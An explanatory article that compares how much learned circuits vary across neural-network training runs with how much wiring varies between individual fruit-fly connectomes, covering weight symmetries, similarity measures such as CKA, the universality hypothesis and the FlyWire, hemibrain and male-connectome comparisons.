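# How much learned circuits differ across training runs, and which interpretability findings generalize

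## What does it mean for two brains or two trained networks to share a circuit?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the parts inside a trained neural network to explain how it computes its outputs. In a typical study, researchers find a small set of parts in one network that together do something recognisable, such as detecting a curve in an image, and work out how they do it. A second network of the same design, trained on the same data, will usually perform about as well as the first, but it may not contain the same parts. A finding about one network may therefore hold for all networks of that kind or be an accident of that one, and researchers can't determine which by studying that network alone.

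Neuroscientists have met the same problem in flies. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, and the first one for a whole adult fruit fly brain covers 139,255 neurons from a single female. Critics had long complained that connectomics draws conclusions from one or two animals. In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked whether this brain was a "snowflake", unlike any other. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, the companion paper that presents the map, argues that one brain's diagram should be useful for studying any normal fly, allowing for differences between the sexes and some unusually variable regions.

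Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats the question for networks as one of generalizing from a sample to a population. Most researchers want to learn about language models in general but study only a sample of them, often a single model. Trott finds no agreed answer to which other models should share a circuit found in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, or why those models should. Trott also points out that researchers would first need to know what makes a circuit in another model the *same* circuit, which is unclear.

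### The parts

A neural network consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. Activations are the values the units take for a particular input, so they vary with the input.

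Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each position in the text has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that a head's work separates into two parts: which positions it takes information from and what information it carries over.

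A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, meaning a weighted combination of units. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a circuit in an image classifier in which a car detector uses earlier features to detect windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated features. One neuron in the same classifier responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

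Because of such neurons, many researchers now look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct activations using a few features from a large dictionary. A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier trained to predict one chosen property from the activations. SAEs and probes are both trained, so a comparison between two networks can also reflect differences between their SAEs or probes.

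In the fly, the nearest thing to a weight is a count of synapses. Fly researchers usually pool these counts by cell type, a group of neurons with the same shape and connections that can be found again in another brain, and an edge is then the set of all synapses from one cell type to another. (In a network circuit, an edge is simply a connection between two components.)

### What stays fixed and what varies

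Laboratory flies can share nearly all their genes and grow up on the same food at the same temperature. Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2025), in *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, still found individual differences in neural activity and behaviour among genetically identical flies. One reason is that development is partly random. *What makes each of us unique?*, a review of research on individuality, gives the example of the dorsal cluster neurons in the fly's visual system, each of which grows at random into one of two target regions. The wiring therefore differs between flies, and also between the left and right halves of one brain, which share a genome and almost the same life history. Rearing conditions also cause variation. Schlegel and colleagues note that protein starvation in the larva can increase the number of one kind of neuron in the adult's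 centre for learning smells.

Experimenters control far more when they compare networks than when they compare brains. A training run is one complete training of a network from random starting weights. Two runs can have exactly the same architecture, data and settings and differ only in the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the training data. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 50 copies of each of their smaller language models this way. Hardware rounding can add a little variation that the seed doesn't control. Chips that add many numbers in parallel don't always add them in the same order, and each order rounds slightly differently. These discrepancies can grow over a long run.

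An experimenter can also keep a network's starting weights and change only the data order, or the reverse. Nobody can do the equivalent with flies, because it would require raising a second fly with the same random variations in development but a different diet.

How much we can learn from repeated training runs depends on which stage the experimenter repeats. Fine-tuning is only the last stage, and ten fine-tuning runs of one base model start from the same weights. They inherit the same internal layout, so agreement among them is weak evidence about what ten networks trained from scratch would contain. Even training from scratch with a new seed is about the mildest change available, since models from different companies also differ in data, architecture and settings. For this reason, Trott treats seeds as the minimal case, where claims about mechanisms should show some robustness if they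 are to generalise at all.

### Why comparing weights one by one fails

Two networks can be the same in every way that matters and still look different if we compare each weight in one with the weight in the same position in the other.

A small network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units and one output. The first hidden unit computes ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) and the second computes ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂). The output is twice the first unit's value minus the second's. The same network can be written with the two hidden units in the opposite order.

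| | Original | Hidden units swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1: weights on x₁ and x₂ | 3, −1 | 1, 2 |
| Hidden unit 2: weights on x₁ and x₂ | 1, 2 | 3, −1 |
| Output: weights on units 1 and 2 | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |
| Output when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 | 2×5 − 4 = 6 | −4 + 2×5 = 6 |

All six weights have changed, but the output is the same for every input. The correlation between the two lists of weights is about −0.57, so a weight-by-weight comparison would make these networks look less alike than two unrelated ones. Even a layer of ten hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orderings. Training doesn't favor any of them, and each function tends to end up wherever the random starting weights put it. Trott points out that the same is true of the attention heads within a layer. The head at position "layer 3, head 1" may therefore do something different in another training run.

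Rotation is the second symmetry, and it's less obvious because it mixes units together. Suppose a hidden layer passes on the activations (10, 5) and the next layer weights them by (2, −1), giving 20 − 5 = 15. Rotating the hidden space by about 53 degrees moves each point (a, b) to (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b), so the activations become (2, 11). If the next layer's weights are rotated by the same angle, they become (2, 1), and the result is still 4 + 11 = 15. Each new coordinate blends both old ones, so reordering the units can't recover the original activations, even though the network computes the same thing. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule that, if activations X feed into weights W, replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix A. A rotation is a special case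 that also preserves lengths and angles.

Activations can be rotated freely only where nothing non-linear happens between the rotation and its undoing. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating the sums before they reach it would cut off different values and change the result. Neurons in a ReLU layer can therefore swap places but can't rotate freely. But layers read from and write to the residual stream by purely linear operations. Elhage and colleagues say that the stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that rotating every matrix that touches it leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

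McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, lists the full set of such symmetries for a small transformer with ReLU neurons. Heads can swap places, and so can neurons. Each head's internal space can rotate. A neuron's incoming weights can be multiplied by a positive factor if its outgoing weights are divided by the same factor. The whole residual stream can also rotate, once the scaling factors of the normalisation steps have been absorbed into the neighbouring weights. Two networks that differ only in these ways perform the same computation with different weights.

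Two training runs can also produce networks that differ in ways no relabelling can remove. One network may use a single attention head for a job that the other spreads over three, or the two may reach the same answers by different methods. Biologists call this degeneracy, meaning that different internal arrangements produce the same function. A useful comparison has to separate degeneracy from relabelling, which comparing the weights directly does not do.

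### Five levels of agreement

Whether two systems share a circuit depends on how much detail has to match. It helps to distinguish five levels.

| Level | Two flies agree when | Two networks agree when |
|---|---|---|
| Individual unit | a particular neuron has a one-to-one counterpart with the same shape and partners | a particular neuron or head has a one-to-one counterpart that responds alike |
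| Type or role | both brains have the cell type, with similar edges, whichever cells belong to it | both have components that do the same job, wherever they sit |
| Representation space | the same stimuli produce population activity with the same pattern of similarities | the same inputs lie at the same relative distances, whatever the rotation |
| Algorithm | signals pass through the same steps from input to output | the networks compute the answer by the same steps |
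| Behaviour | the flies make the same choices | the networks give the same outputs |

If every unit and connection in two networks matched, their representations, the steps they follow and their behaviour would match too. Matching behaviour guarantees none of the other similarities, and the kinds of similarity in between don't form a strict order. Two networks could have very similar representations at some layer but compute them differently, or follow the same steps with different components. Networks that give the same answers on a test set can also differ on inputs that nobody tried.

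A lot of confusion comes from using evidence about one level to support a claim about another. A study that names particular heads describes individual units in one model, but it is their role that might carry over to other models. Trott calls a shared role functional correspondence, and treats it as the minimum for saying that two models have the same circuit. He adds four other ways in which circuits might correspond: they might sit at similar depths, appear at similar points in training, relate to other components in similar ways, or occupy similar regions of weight space or activation space. Induction heads illustrate the relational kind. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token after it will come next. They depend on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token, so an induction head is identified partly by its relation to that earlier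 head.

### Best-match scoring and centred kernel alignment

Best-match scoring solves the ordering problem by finding each unit's closest counterpart. Bali and colleagues apply it to attention heads. They run a fixed set of prompts through two models and record each head's attention matrix, a table of how strongly each position draws on every other. They then compare one head from the first model with each head in the same layer of the second, averaging the cosine similarity between their matrices over the prompts. Cosine similarity is 1 when the two patterns are proportional. The highest average is the head's score against that model, so averages of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 would give a score of 0.9. The head's stability is the mean of these scores over all the other training runs. Rotation isn't a problem here because the rows and columns of an attention matrix are positions in the text, which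 mean the same thing in every model.

The score compares only where heads attend, so two heads with matching patterns could be moving different information. Two heads in one model can both match the same head in the other. If a single head does a job in one model and several heads share it in another, the score may be low even if the layers as a whole do the same thing. Unrelated heads usually score above zero because attention values are never negative, and taking the highest of many values raises the score further. Bali and colleagues saw slightly higher scores when they let heads match across all layers, as one would expect from the larger pool of candidates.

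Schlegel and colleagues use a stricter test in flies. They count neurons as a cell type when each one resembles a group in another brain more closely than it resembles any other neuron in its own. A best-match score alone doesn't include this within-brain comparison, so a value like 0.7 means little without a separate baseline.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) drops the search for counterparts and compares whole layers. Run the same n inputs through both networks. Put the first network's activations in a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and the second's in a table Y, and subtract from each column its mean. Then, within each network separately, take the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives an n-by-n table of how similarly that network represents each pair of inputs, and the two tables have the same size even if one network has far more units. CKA is the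 cosine of the angle between these tables. In the linear version that Kornblith and colleagues mostly use, it works out as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. According to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), CKA is among the most widely used measures for comparing networks.

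Swapping units, rotating the space or multiplying all the activations by one constant leaves CKA unchanged, so a network compared with a rotated copy of itself scores exactly 1. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should not be invariant to every invertible linear change, even though the next layer could undo those too. They prove that when a layer has at least as many units as there are input examples, and the activations have full rank, such a measure gives every network the same score. They add that training is sensitive to the relative scale of different directions, so a measure that discards it loses meaningful information.

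Because CKA preserves differences in scale between directions, those with high variance dominate the score. Suppose each of two networks has one direction with variance 10 and another with variance 1. The large directions match perfectly, and the small ones are uncorrelated with each other and with the large ones. Kornblith and colleagues' formula then gives 100/101, or about 0.99. A feature encoded in the first network's small direction could be missing from the second network with little effect on the score. CKA also doesn't show which units correspond, or whether later layers use what the two networks have in common. A high score is evidence that the representations agree on the inputs tested, but concluding that the networks use the same algorithm requires other evidence.

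### The universality hypothesis

Universality is the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as the third of three deliberately speculative claims: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their evidence, which they described as anecdotal, was mainly that two kinds of low-level feature kept appearing in different image models: curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine detail and smooth texture.

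They also argue that a proper test needs more than correlation between units in two networks, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would fire on many of the same pictures despite being importantly different features. Best-match scores based on correlation can therefore be high for two different features. A researcher would have to characterise several features carefully, show that those same features form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

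The answer affects how researchers should study neural networks. Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in one model after another. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, in which some lessons transfer and others have to be learned afresh for each model.

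*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) gives two definitions within this range. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that there are common underlying principles, which each model implements through somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Because the order of units is arbitrary, even the strong form can sensibly require only that models agree on types and roles, not that the same unit appears in the same position. The weak form requires agreement only at roughly the level of the algorithm, and the paper's experiments on small networks favoured it.

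If the strong form holds, the components of a circuit found in one model carry over to the next. If only the weak form holds, the general method of computation carries over, but researchers have to find the components again in each model. The weak form is also much harder to refute, because "underlying principles" can be arbitrarily abstract, and any two networks that solve the same task have something in common at a high enough level of abstraction. It becomes testable when researchers specify which solutions the principles allow and rule out, then check whether new training runs produce only the allowed ones.

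## How much does wiring differ between individual fruit flies?

Researchers can map a second fly and count what recurs, although they can't rerun the first fly's development with a new seed. FlyWire is the connectome of a whole female brain. The hemibrain, an earlier partial connectome from another female, covers most of one half of the central brain and parts of one optic lobe (the visual region on each side of the head). Schlegel and colleagues compared the two, which gave them three hemispheres from two animals because FlyWire includes both halves of the brain.

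The two halves of the FlyWire brain work as replicates because they share a genome, life history, chemical preparation, microscope and reconstruction software. Differences between them probably come from chance during development or errors in the map. Comparing FlyWire with the hemibrain, which came from another fly, adds variation between flies and technical differences between the two projects, which used different kinds of electron microscopy. We can therefore learn little from a mismatch between the two flies until we know how often the same sort of mismatch appears between the two sides of one fly.

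### Nearly every neuron has a lookalike

Schlegel and colleagues first compared the neurons by shape. They warped the hemibrain's neurons into FlyWire's coordinates and scored pairs with a program called NBLAST, which treats a neuron as a cloud of points, each with a position and a direction. For every point in one neuron, NBLAST finds the nearest point in the other, and the score rises when the two points lie close together and run the same way. A small neuron can fit inside a large one but not the reverse, so they scored each pair in both directions and kept the lower score. They then took 237 hemibrain neurons from across the range of scores and checked the five best candidates for each by eye. Extrapolating from that sample, they expect 99% of hemibrain neurons to have a very similar neuron in FlyWire.

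Cell numbers agree closely too. FlyWire has about 32,000 neurons that lie entirely within the central brain, and the left and right counts differ by only 27. Most of these neurons descend from about 120 stem cells on each side, and groups with the same origin differ in size by 3% on average between the sides. FlyWire's groups are about 5% larger than the hemibrain's. However, on the left side of FlyWire, a large bundle of axons from two types of visual neuron takes an unusual route around the stalk of the mushroom body, the centre for learning smells, but still reaches its normal targets. Schlegel and colleagues found such oddities in only 0.4% of central brain neurons.

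The 99% figure, though, means only that the other brain contains a plausible counterpart. It doesn't establish which of several similar neurons is the right one, which was the difficult part.

### A third of the proposed cell types did not reappear

Researchers had sorted the hemibrain's neurons into 5,235 types by shape. About 90% of those types were new, and the evidence for each came from one hemisphere of one fly. Schlegel and colleagues treated every type as a prediction that a distinct group of neurons with the same properties should exist in both halves of FlyWire. They accepted a match only after a person had inspected it, and they used connections to settle the difficult cases. They had to start with shape because researchers can compare two neurons' partners across brains only if some of those partners have already been named in both, and the easy shape matches provided those names.

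| What happened to the hemibrain type | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found unambiguously in FlyWire | 2,920 | 56% |
| Found, but only after merging it with another type or splitting it | 664 | 13% |
| Not found | 1,651 | 32% |

Some types fail to match because the hemibrain sample ends partway through many neurons, and a type is hard to recognise if its most distinctive branch lies outside the sample. But Schlegel and colleagues more often ran into chains of similar types, and they don't think truncation is the main reason. Imagine four types, A to D, where each closely resembles the next but A and D look nothing alike. If one brain happens to have a visible gap between B and C, a careful anatomist would draw a line there. In the next brain, the gap may fall somewhere else or be absent. Every neuron still has a lookalike in the other brain, so 99% of neurons can match even when a third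 of the types fail to.

When Schlegel and colleagues clustered unmatched neurons from both flies together, neurons of one hemibrain type split up and grouped with neurons of other types. They concluded that most of the missing types are not robust to variation between individuals, though they conceded that a negative is hard to prove and that more work might recover some of them. The finest distinctions were the least reproducible. The hemibrain's researchers had also divided some shape types into 640 subtypes that differed only in their connections, and Schlegel and colleagues could re-identify just 14% of these. They suspect that repeatedly clustering neurons by their connections within a single brain tends to produce groups that reflect that brain's peculiarities.

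They addressed this by requiring a type's neurons to have closer matches in another brain than in their own, which makes reproducibility part of the definition. To apply this definition, they pooled the neurons of all three hemispheres, built a tree that joins the most similar neurons first, and took the smallest branches that contain roughly equal numbers from every hemisphere. This excludes divisions that exist in only one brain, because they can't produce balanced branches.

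The procedure can split types as well as merge them. Every hemisphere has six neurons of a type called AOTU063. They form one group by shape but two by connections, and each of the two has equal numbers from the three hemispheres, so the old type probably contained two types. The results were messier in the fan-shaped body, part of the fly's navigation centre. The procedure sorted 897 neurons there into 114 types, compared with 146 in the hemibrain. Only 44% of the new types corresponded one-to-one with an old type, and 33% recombined neurons from several old types. The hemibrain's researchers had split types when in doubt, reasoning that others could merge them later. That policy worked less well than they had hoped, because merging can't fix a boundary in the wrong place.

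Cell types that match on both sides of one fly's brain may still not hold in another fly. FlyWire covers large regions that the hemibrain doesn't, and Schlegel and colleagues had to define provisional types there from FlyWire's two hemispheres alone. To test how reliable such types are, they used the same method on 25 families of neurons that the hemibrain contains in full. When they added the hemibrain, a third hemisphere from a second fly, 70% of the types needed at most a simple merge or split, or 84% if we disregard cases in which a single neuron changed groups. The remaining 16% to 30% needed more serious revision. They recommend using at least three hemispheres to define a type, partly because variation can be correlated between the two sides of an animal.

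The nematode *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, has been an easier case. Schlegel and colleagues note that later connectomes and molecular data clearly support the 118 cell types that researchers inferred from the first map.

### Strong connections recur, weak ones often don't

Schlegel and colleagues compared connections among 2,954 of the types they had matched. They collected the 572,980 edges that appeared in at least one hemisphere, counting an edge as present if it had even one synapse. FlyWire contains 53% of the hemibrain's edges. Within FlyWire, 61% of the edges on the left appear on the right, and 59% of those on the right appear on the left, so most of the mismatch between two flies also exists between the two sides of one fly's brain.

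Whether an edge recurs depends mainly on its strength, which the researchers measured both as a synapse count and as a share of the receiving cell type's total input.

| Edge seen in one hemisphere | Chance of finding it elsewhere | Share of all edges | Share of all synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 synapse (in the hemibrain) | 42% in a single FlyWire hemisphere, 16% in both | – | – |
| More than 10 synapses | over 90% | 16% | about 79% |
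| At least 0.9% of the target's input | over 90% | 7% | 54% |
| Above 2.6% of the target's input, or 31 synapses | about 99% | – | – |

Two flies can differ in many of their edges and still agree on most of their synapses, because most edges contain only a few synapses. Suppose a cell type in one fly receives 100 synapses: 16 from each of five strong partners and one from each of twenty weak ones. If all the strong edges but only half of the weak ones recur in another fly, the two flies share 15 of 25 edges, or 60%, but those edges contain 90 of the first fly's 100 synapses.

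When the researchers measured an edge's strength as a share of input, the recurrence curve for the two sides of one fly was almost identical to the curve for two different flies. So an edge is hardly more likely to be missing in another fly than on the other side of the same fly.

In their discussion section, Schlegel and colleagues give slightly different figures, with reliable edges making up "7–16% of edges but 50–70% of synapses". The lower ends of these ranges fit the 0.9% criterion. The 16% comes from the ten-synapse criterion, but in the results section it is paired with about 79% of synapses, and the paper doesn't explain why the discussion gives 70%. The 54% and 79% figures are safer to use because the results tie each to a stated threshold. Schlegel and colleagues also call over half of the connectome graph a snowflake, although 53% of hemibrain edges did recur. A stricter test,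 such as requiring an edge in every hemisphere, would push the non-recurring share above half. They conclude overall that the fly brain is not a snowflake, because the edges that fail to recur are mostly weak.

These percentages describe the more consistent part of the brain. Schlegel and colleagues included an edge only if they could identify the cell types at both ends in both flies, which left out the third of hemibrain types that they couldn't find again. They also excluded some populations that vary a lot in number or that the edge of the hemibrain cuts through. And a threshold that works on average can fail for a particular neuron. One descending neuron, which carries signals from the brain to the nerve cord, receives 34 synapses from a certain partner on the right side of FlyWire, but none from that partner on the left side or in the hemibrain. A researcher who had mapped only that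 right hemisphere would have ranked the connection among the most likely to recur.

Schlegel and colleagues assume that connections critical to brain function should be consistent across brains, but they call the evidence linking synapse number to functional strength very limited and warn that edges below the threshold may still contribute. *Uncovering Sex Differences in the Drosophila Ventral Nerve Cord Through Connectome Alignment* (2026) similarly infers that a circuit preserved across individuals probably faces strong developmental and functional constraints. The developmental constraint is easier to accept, because if an edge recurs, something in development produces it reliably. Finding out whether the fly needs that edge requires silencing it and observing the effect.

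### Following one edge of 30 synapses

Checking only whether an edge is present is a crude comparison, because two flies can both have the edge and differ several-fold in its strength. Schlegel and colleagues therefore also asked whether an edge of a given strength appears elsewhere, and how strong it is there.

| A 30-synapse edge becomes | From the hemibrain to FlyWire | From FlyWire's left side to its right |
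|---|---|---|
| On average | 29 synapses | 31 synapses |
| In the weakest quarter of cases | fewer than 13 | 21 or fewer |
| In the weakest 5% of cases | 1 or 2 | 1 to 8 |

A model of another fly that used 30 synapses for every edge with that count in the hemibrain would be almost exactly right on average, but one in four of those edges would really have fewer than 15. The correlation between edge strengths hardly reflects this variation. It is 0.97 between the two sides of FlyWire and 0.8 between the two flies, but a few very strong edges dominate it, because some connections in the adult fly have thousands of synapses. It can therefore stay high while edges of middling strength vary widely.

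The strength of a connection, unlike its presence, looks noticeably less stable between flies than within one. Some of this variation may come from the data rather than the flies, because a connectome is an incomplete and slightly inaccurate record of a brain. A neuron's finest branches often get detached during reconstruction, and their synapses are then not assigned to any neuron. The software that detects synapses also makes errors. In FlyWire, about 28% of the synapses it reports are false, and it misses about 23% of the real ones.

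To estimate the effect, Schlegel and colleagues simulated a complete connectome and introduced the same flaws. They started from the edges on FlyWire's left side and scaled each one up to allow for missing synapses. In the input region of the left mushroom body, for instance, only 52.5% of synapses on the receiving side belong to a reconstructed neuron, so they multiplied edges there by 1.9. They then drew synapses at random until they reached the real level of completeness, and added and deleted some to imitate detection errors. Each round produced two versions of every edge, one with the left side's completeness and one with the right's. From 500 rounds, they estimated how much the two sides would differ if the underlying brain were perfectly symmetrical.

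Random loss of synapses can by itself produce sizable differences in measured connection strength. At the mushroom body's completion rate, an observed edge of 30 synapses implies about 57 real ones. If each of those 57 has a 52.5% chance of being captured, two independent samples will differ by seven or more synapses over a fifth of the time, before any detection errors. The researchers report a real edge with this gap between two cell types in another part of the brain. It has 30 synapses on the left of FlyWire and 23 on the right, a difference well within the range of noise in their model.

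Overall, 65% of left–right pairs fell between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the simulated noise, and nearly 100% did for the weakest edges. If technical noise were the only cause of variation, about 90% of all pairs should fall in that range, so the shortfall is evidence of biological differences between the two sides. The pairs within the range may also differ biologically, but by too little to distinguish from noise. As a rule of thumb, Schlegel and colleagues advise against interpreting any difference in strength of 30% or less.

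They describe the excess over the model as a lower bound on biological variability. That claim may be a little too strong, because the model loses synapses one at a time, while a twig that breaks off in a real reconstruction takes all its synapses with it. Clumped losses vary more than independent ones, so the true technical noise could be larger than the simulated noise and the biological remainder smaller. The model also covers only the two sides of FlyWire, and only edges of up to 30 synapses. Nobody has yet determined how much of the extra spread between the hemibrain and FlyWire comes from the flies and how much from the microscopes.

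### A male fly and another female

Researchers have since tested the FlyWire catalogue against two more connectomes. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The published abstract gives totals of 166,700 neurons and 11,710 cell types. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) describes the other connectome, BANC (Brain And Nerve Cord), which comes from another female.

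The catalogue of cell types seems to be stabilizing. When Schlegel and colleagues matched the hemibrain to FlyWire, they had to revise over 44% of hemibrain types (the second and third rows of the table above). The 2025 preprint *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* reports revising only about 4% of FlyWire neurons after the male connectome became available. The first percentage counts types and the second counts neurons, so a type with hundreds of members counts once in the first and hundreds of times in the second. Still, the drop is too large for that to be the whole explanation. The hemibrain types were based on one hemisphere, whereas the FlyWire types had already been compared across at least two, and often three.

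BANC supports the same conclusion less directly. Its researchers mostly searched for the best match among existing types instead of defining new ones, and they linked 147,846 neurons to a label already in use, including 93.1% of those in the central brain and nerve cord. A high match rate means that the existing catalogue is good enough to describe a new fly, but it is weaker evidence than independent rediscovery, because a search for the nearest label will tend to find one. For matched pairs of types, connection strengths agreed well with earlier datasets, though both neurons are identified for only 18% of BANC's synapses. The researchers attribute the neurons they couldn't match to variation between datasets, which they say may come from genes, noise in development or limits in the data. These causes are very hard to separate in a single new fly.

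A neuron type missing from one hemisphere may still be present in the other. In FlyWire, each optic lobe contains exactly one LoVP109 neuron. An earlier paper described only the male's right optic lobe, where the type was missing. The complete male map later showed the neuron in the left lobe, and Berg and colleagues attributed its absence on the right to a developmental error. They estimate that such errors affect fewer than 1% of neurons in each hemisphere. If errors on the two sides are independent, the chance of losing a neuron from both is below 0.01%, which comes to about three pairs of neurons in the central brain. The errors may not be independent, since Schlegel and colleagues found signs that variation can be shared between the sides. But Berg and colleagues found more than 1,000 neurons that exist only in the male, far too many for such errors to explain.

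Based on this experience, they recommend comparing graphs of cell types rather than raw graphs, in which every neuron is a separate node. They doubt that anyone will extract biological differences from two raw graphs. For example, suppose a type has three neurons and makes 12 synapses onto some target. In one fly, all 12 come from a single neuron, and in another, each neuron contributes four. The first fly's raw graph has one edge and the second's has three, and there is no way to tell from the graphs which of the second fly's neurons corresponds to the connected neuron in the first. In the type graphs, both flies have the same edge with the same strength.

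Pooling discards information that may matter. Wernet and Silies (2026), in *Imprecision in Vision*, review evidence that cells of one type within the fly's visual system differ in the number and identity of their partners and in their relative numbers of synapses. They argue that cells of the same type may routinely perform somewhat different computations. A type graph would not show these differences, so two flies with the same type-level wiring may still differ cell by cell, just as two networks can have the same roles filled by differently arranged components.

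### Sex differences or individual differences?

The male connectome was meant mainly for comparing the sexes, but it comes from one male, so any difference between it and FlyWire might be a sex difference or merely a difference between two flies. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, Google Research's account of the project, say that where the sexes are alike, the two maps let researchers begin to see how much individuals vary. But that requires already knowing where the sexes are alike, which is what the comparison was meant to establish.

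In the preprint, Berg and colleagues tried to address this by first dropping edges too weak to trust. They removed those below 8 synapses in the male or below 11 in FlyWire, which cut the graph from 3.74 million edges to 721,000. They rescaled the male's edges to allow for the two datasets' different yields. Then, for each edge, they divided the difference between the male and female averages by the typical difference between left and right within a fly. This ratio is high for an edge with 40 and 44 synapses on the two sides of the male and 10 and 14 in the female. It is low for an edge with 45 and 15 in the male and 5 and 25 in the female, even though the male's average is twice as high.

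A fly's left and right sides are poor substitutes for separate animals here, because anything that affects the whole fly or the whole dataset affects both sides. Because such an effect is consistent across sides, the test counts it as a difference between the sexes. This happened often. Berg and colleagues had already sorted cell types by shape into those that look the same in both sexes and those that don't. Among edges joining two types that look the same, the test flagged about 72,000, or 11%, as different. They reviewed the 500 types that came up most often and reclassified fewer than five. For most of the others, the flagged differences came from segmentation errors or from inconsistent definitions of types between the datasets. They left all these edges out of their totals, so they may also have discarded some real differences.

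Real individual differences can produce a wrong test result in the same way. FlyWire has almost twice as many neurons of one Kenyon cell type in the mushroom body as the hemibrain does, and the surplus appears on both sides. Both flies are female, but if one had been male, this would have looked like a clear sex difference.

A third animal helps a lot in interpreting a difference between two. In the male, the neurons that relay smells into the brain seemed to receive more input from the sensory cells of the antenna and less from local neurons than in FlyWire. When Berg and colleagues added the hemibrain, the other female, it resembled the male. FlyWire's difference from both very likely came from differences in microscopy and segmentation.

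Gene expression provides a check that doesn't depend on wiring. Two genes, *fruitless* and *doublesex*, control much of the sexual development of the fly's nervous system. Berg and colleagues labelled the neurons that express them by aligning the connectome with microscope images of other flies. In the central brain, 89% of male-specific neurons express at least one of the two genes, compared with 6.4% of neurons that look the same in both sexes. If the male-specific neurons were mostly one fly's peculiarities, there would be no reason to expect this difference. The link is weaker for neurons that both sexes have but in different shapes, of which 61% express one of the genes. Incomplete expression data or other mechanisms may account for some of the remainder.

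Male and female flies share nearly all their cell types. The published paper counts 8,069 types that look the same in both sexes, 138 that differ in shape, 289 found only in the male and 71 found only in the female. It is less certain how much of the wiring differs. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that 12% of neurons in the male brain and 4% in the female have wiring that differs between the sexes. The preprint had put these at 18% and 8%. Both versions used the same flies, so much of the earlier estimate depended on how the researchers handled the data.

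Even the total number of cells is in dispute. *Sexual dimorphism in the cell number of the adult Drosophila brain* (2026) reports a sex difference in cell number for one wild-type strain, but the male and female connectomes have very similar numbers of neurons. The paper lists method, genotype, the kinds of cell counted and variation between individuals as possible reasons. In the nerve cord, Stürner and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative connectomics of Drosophila descending and ascending neurons*, measured normal variation before looking for sex differences. They compared the neurons that run between brain and cord across sides, individuals and sexes, and found 97% of the types known from light microscopy in all three of their datasets.

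Together, these comparisons cover at most seven hemispheres from four adult brains (FlyWire, the hemibrain, the male and BANC). A figure such as "edges above ten synapses recur more than 90% of the time" is a well-supported average over many thousands of edges in two flies, and we can use it to judge how far to trust a typical strong edge. But any one edge has been observed only a handful of times, mostly in left–right pairs from the same fly, so nobody can yet say which connections vary across the population and which just happened to differ in the mapped flies.

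## Do wiring differences change how flies behave?

Comparing two flies' connectomes can reveal thousands of differing edges, but not which of those differences affect behaviour. In some circuits, a large wiring difference seems to leave function intact because other differences in the circuit offset it. In others, a difference of a few axons is associated with a measurable difference in behaviour. The evidence for preserved function is mostly indirect, but researchers have tested some of the behavioural effects in living flies.

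### A mushroom body with a third more cells

The mushroom body consists mainly of Kenyon cells, which receive smell information from about 50 types of projection neuron. Each type relays the signal from one kind of smell receptor and so acts as a separate odour channel. Schlegel and colleagues counted 2,580 and 2,597 Kenyon cells on the two sides of FlyWire but only 1,917 in the hemibrain. Most of the extra cells are of one type, KCg-m.

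The extra cells share roughly the same supply of connections. In both flies, about 55% of the output that projection neurons send to Kenyon cells goes to KCg-m cells, and a typical connection is about equally strong. But each KCg-m cell in FlyWire samples fewer odour channels, with averages of 5.74 and 5.89 on the two sides of the brain, compared with 8.76 in the hemibrain.

A single giant neuron inhibits all the Kenyon cells, and it also sends a nearly constant share of its output to the KCg-m cells. Suppose 600 cells share 6,000 excitatory synapses and 1,800 inhibitory ones. Each cell then gets 10 excitatory and 3 inhibitory synapses on average. If 1,000 cells share the same totals, each gets 6 and 1.8, so the ratio of excitation to inhibition stays the same. As a group, the KCg-m cells also supply a similar share of the input to the mushroom body's output neurons in both flies.

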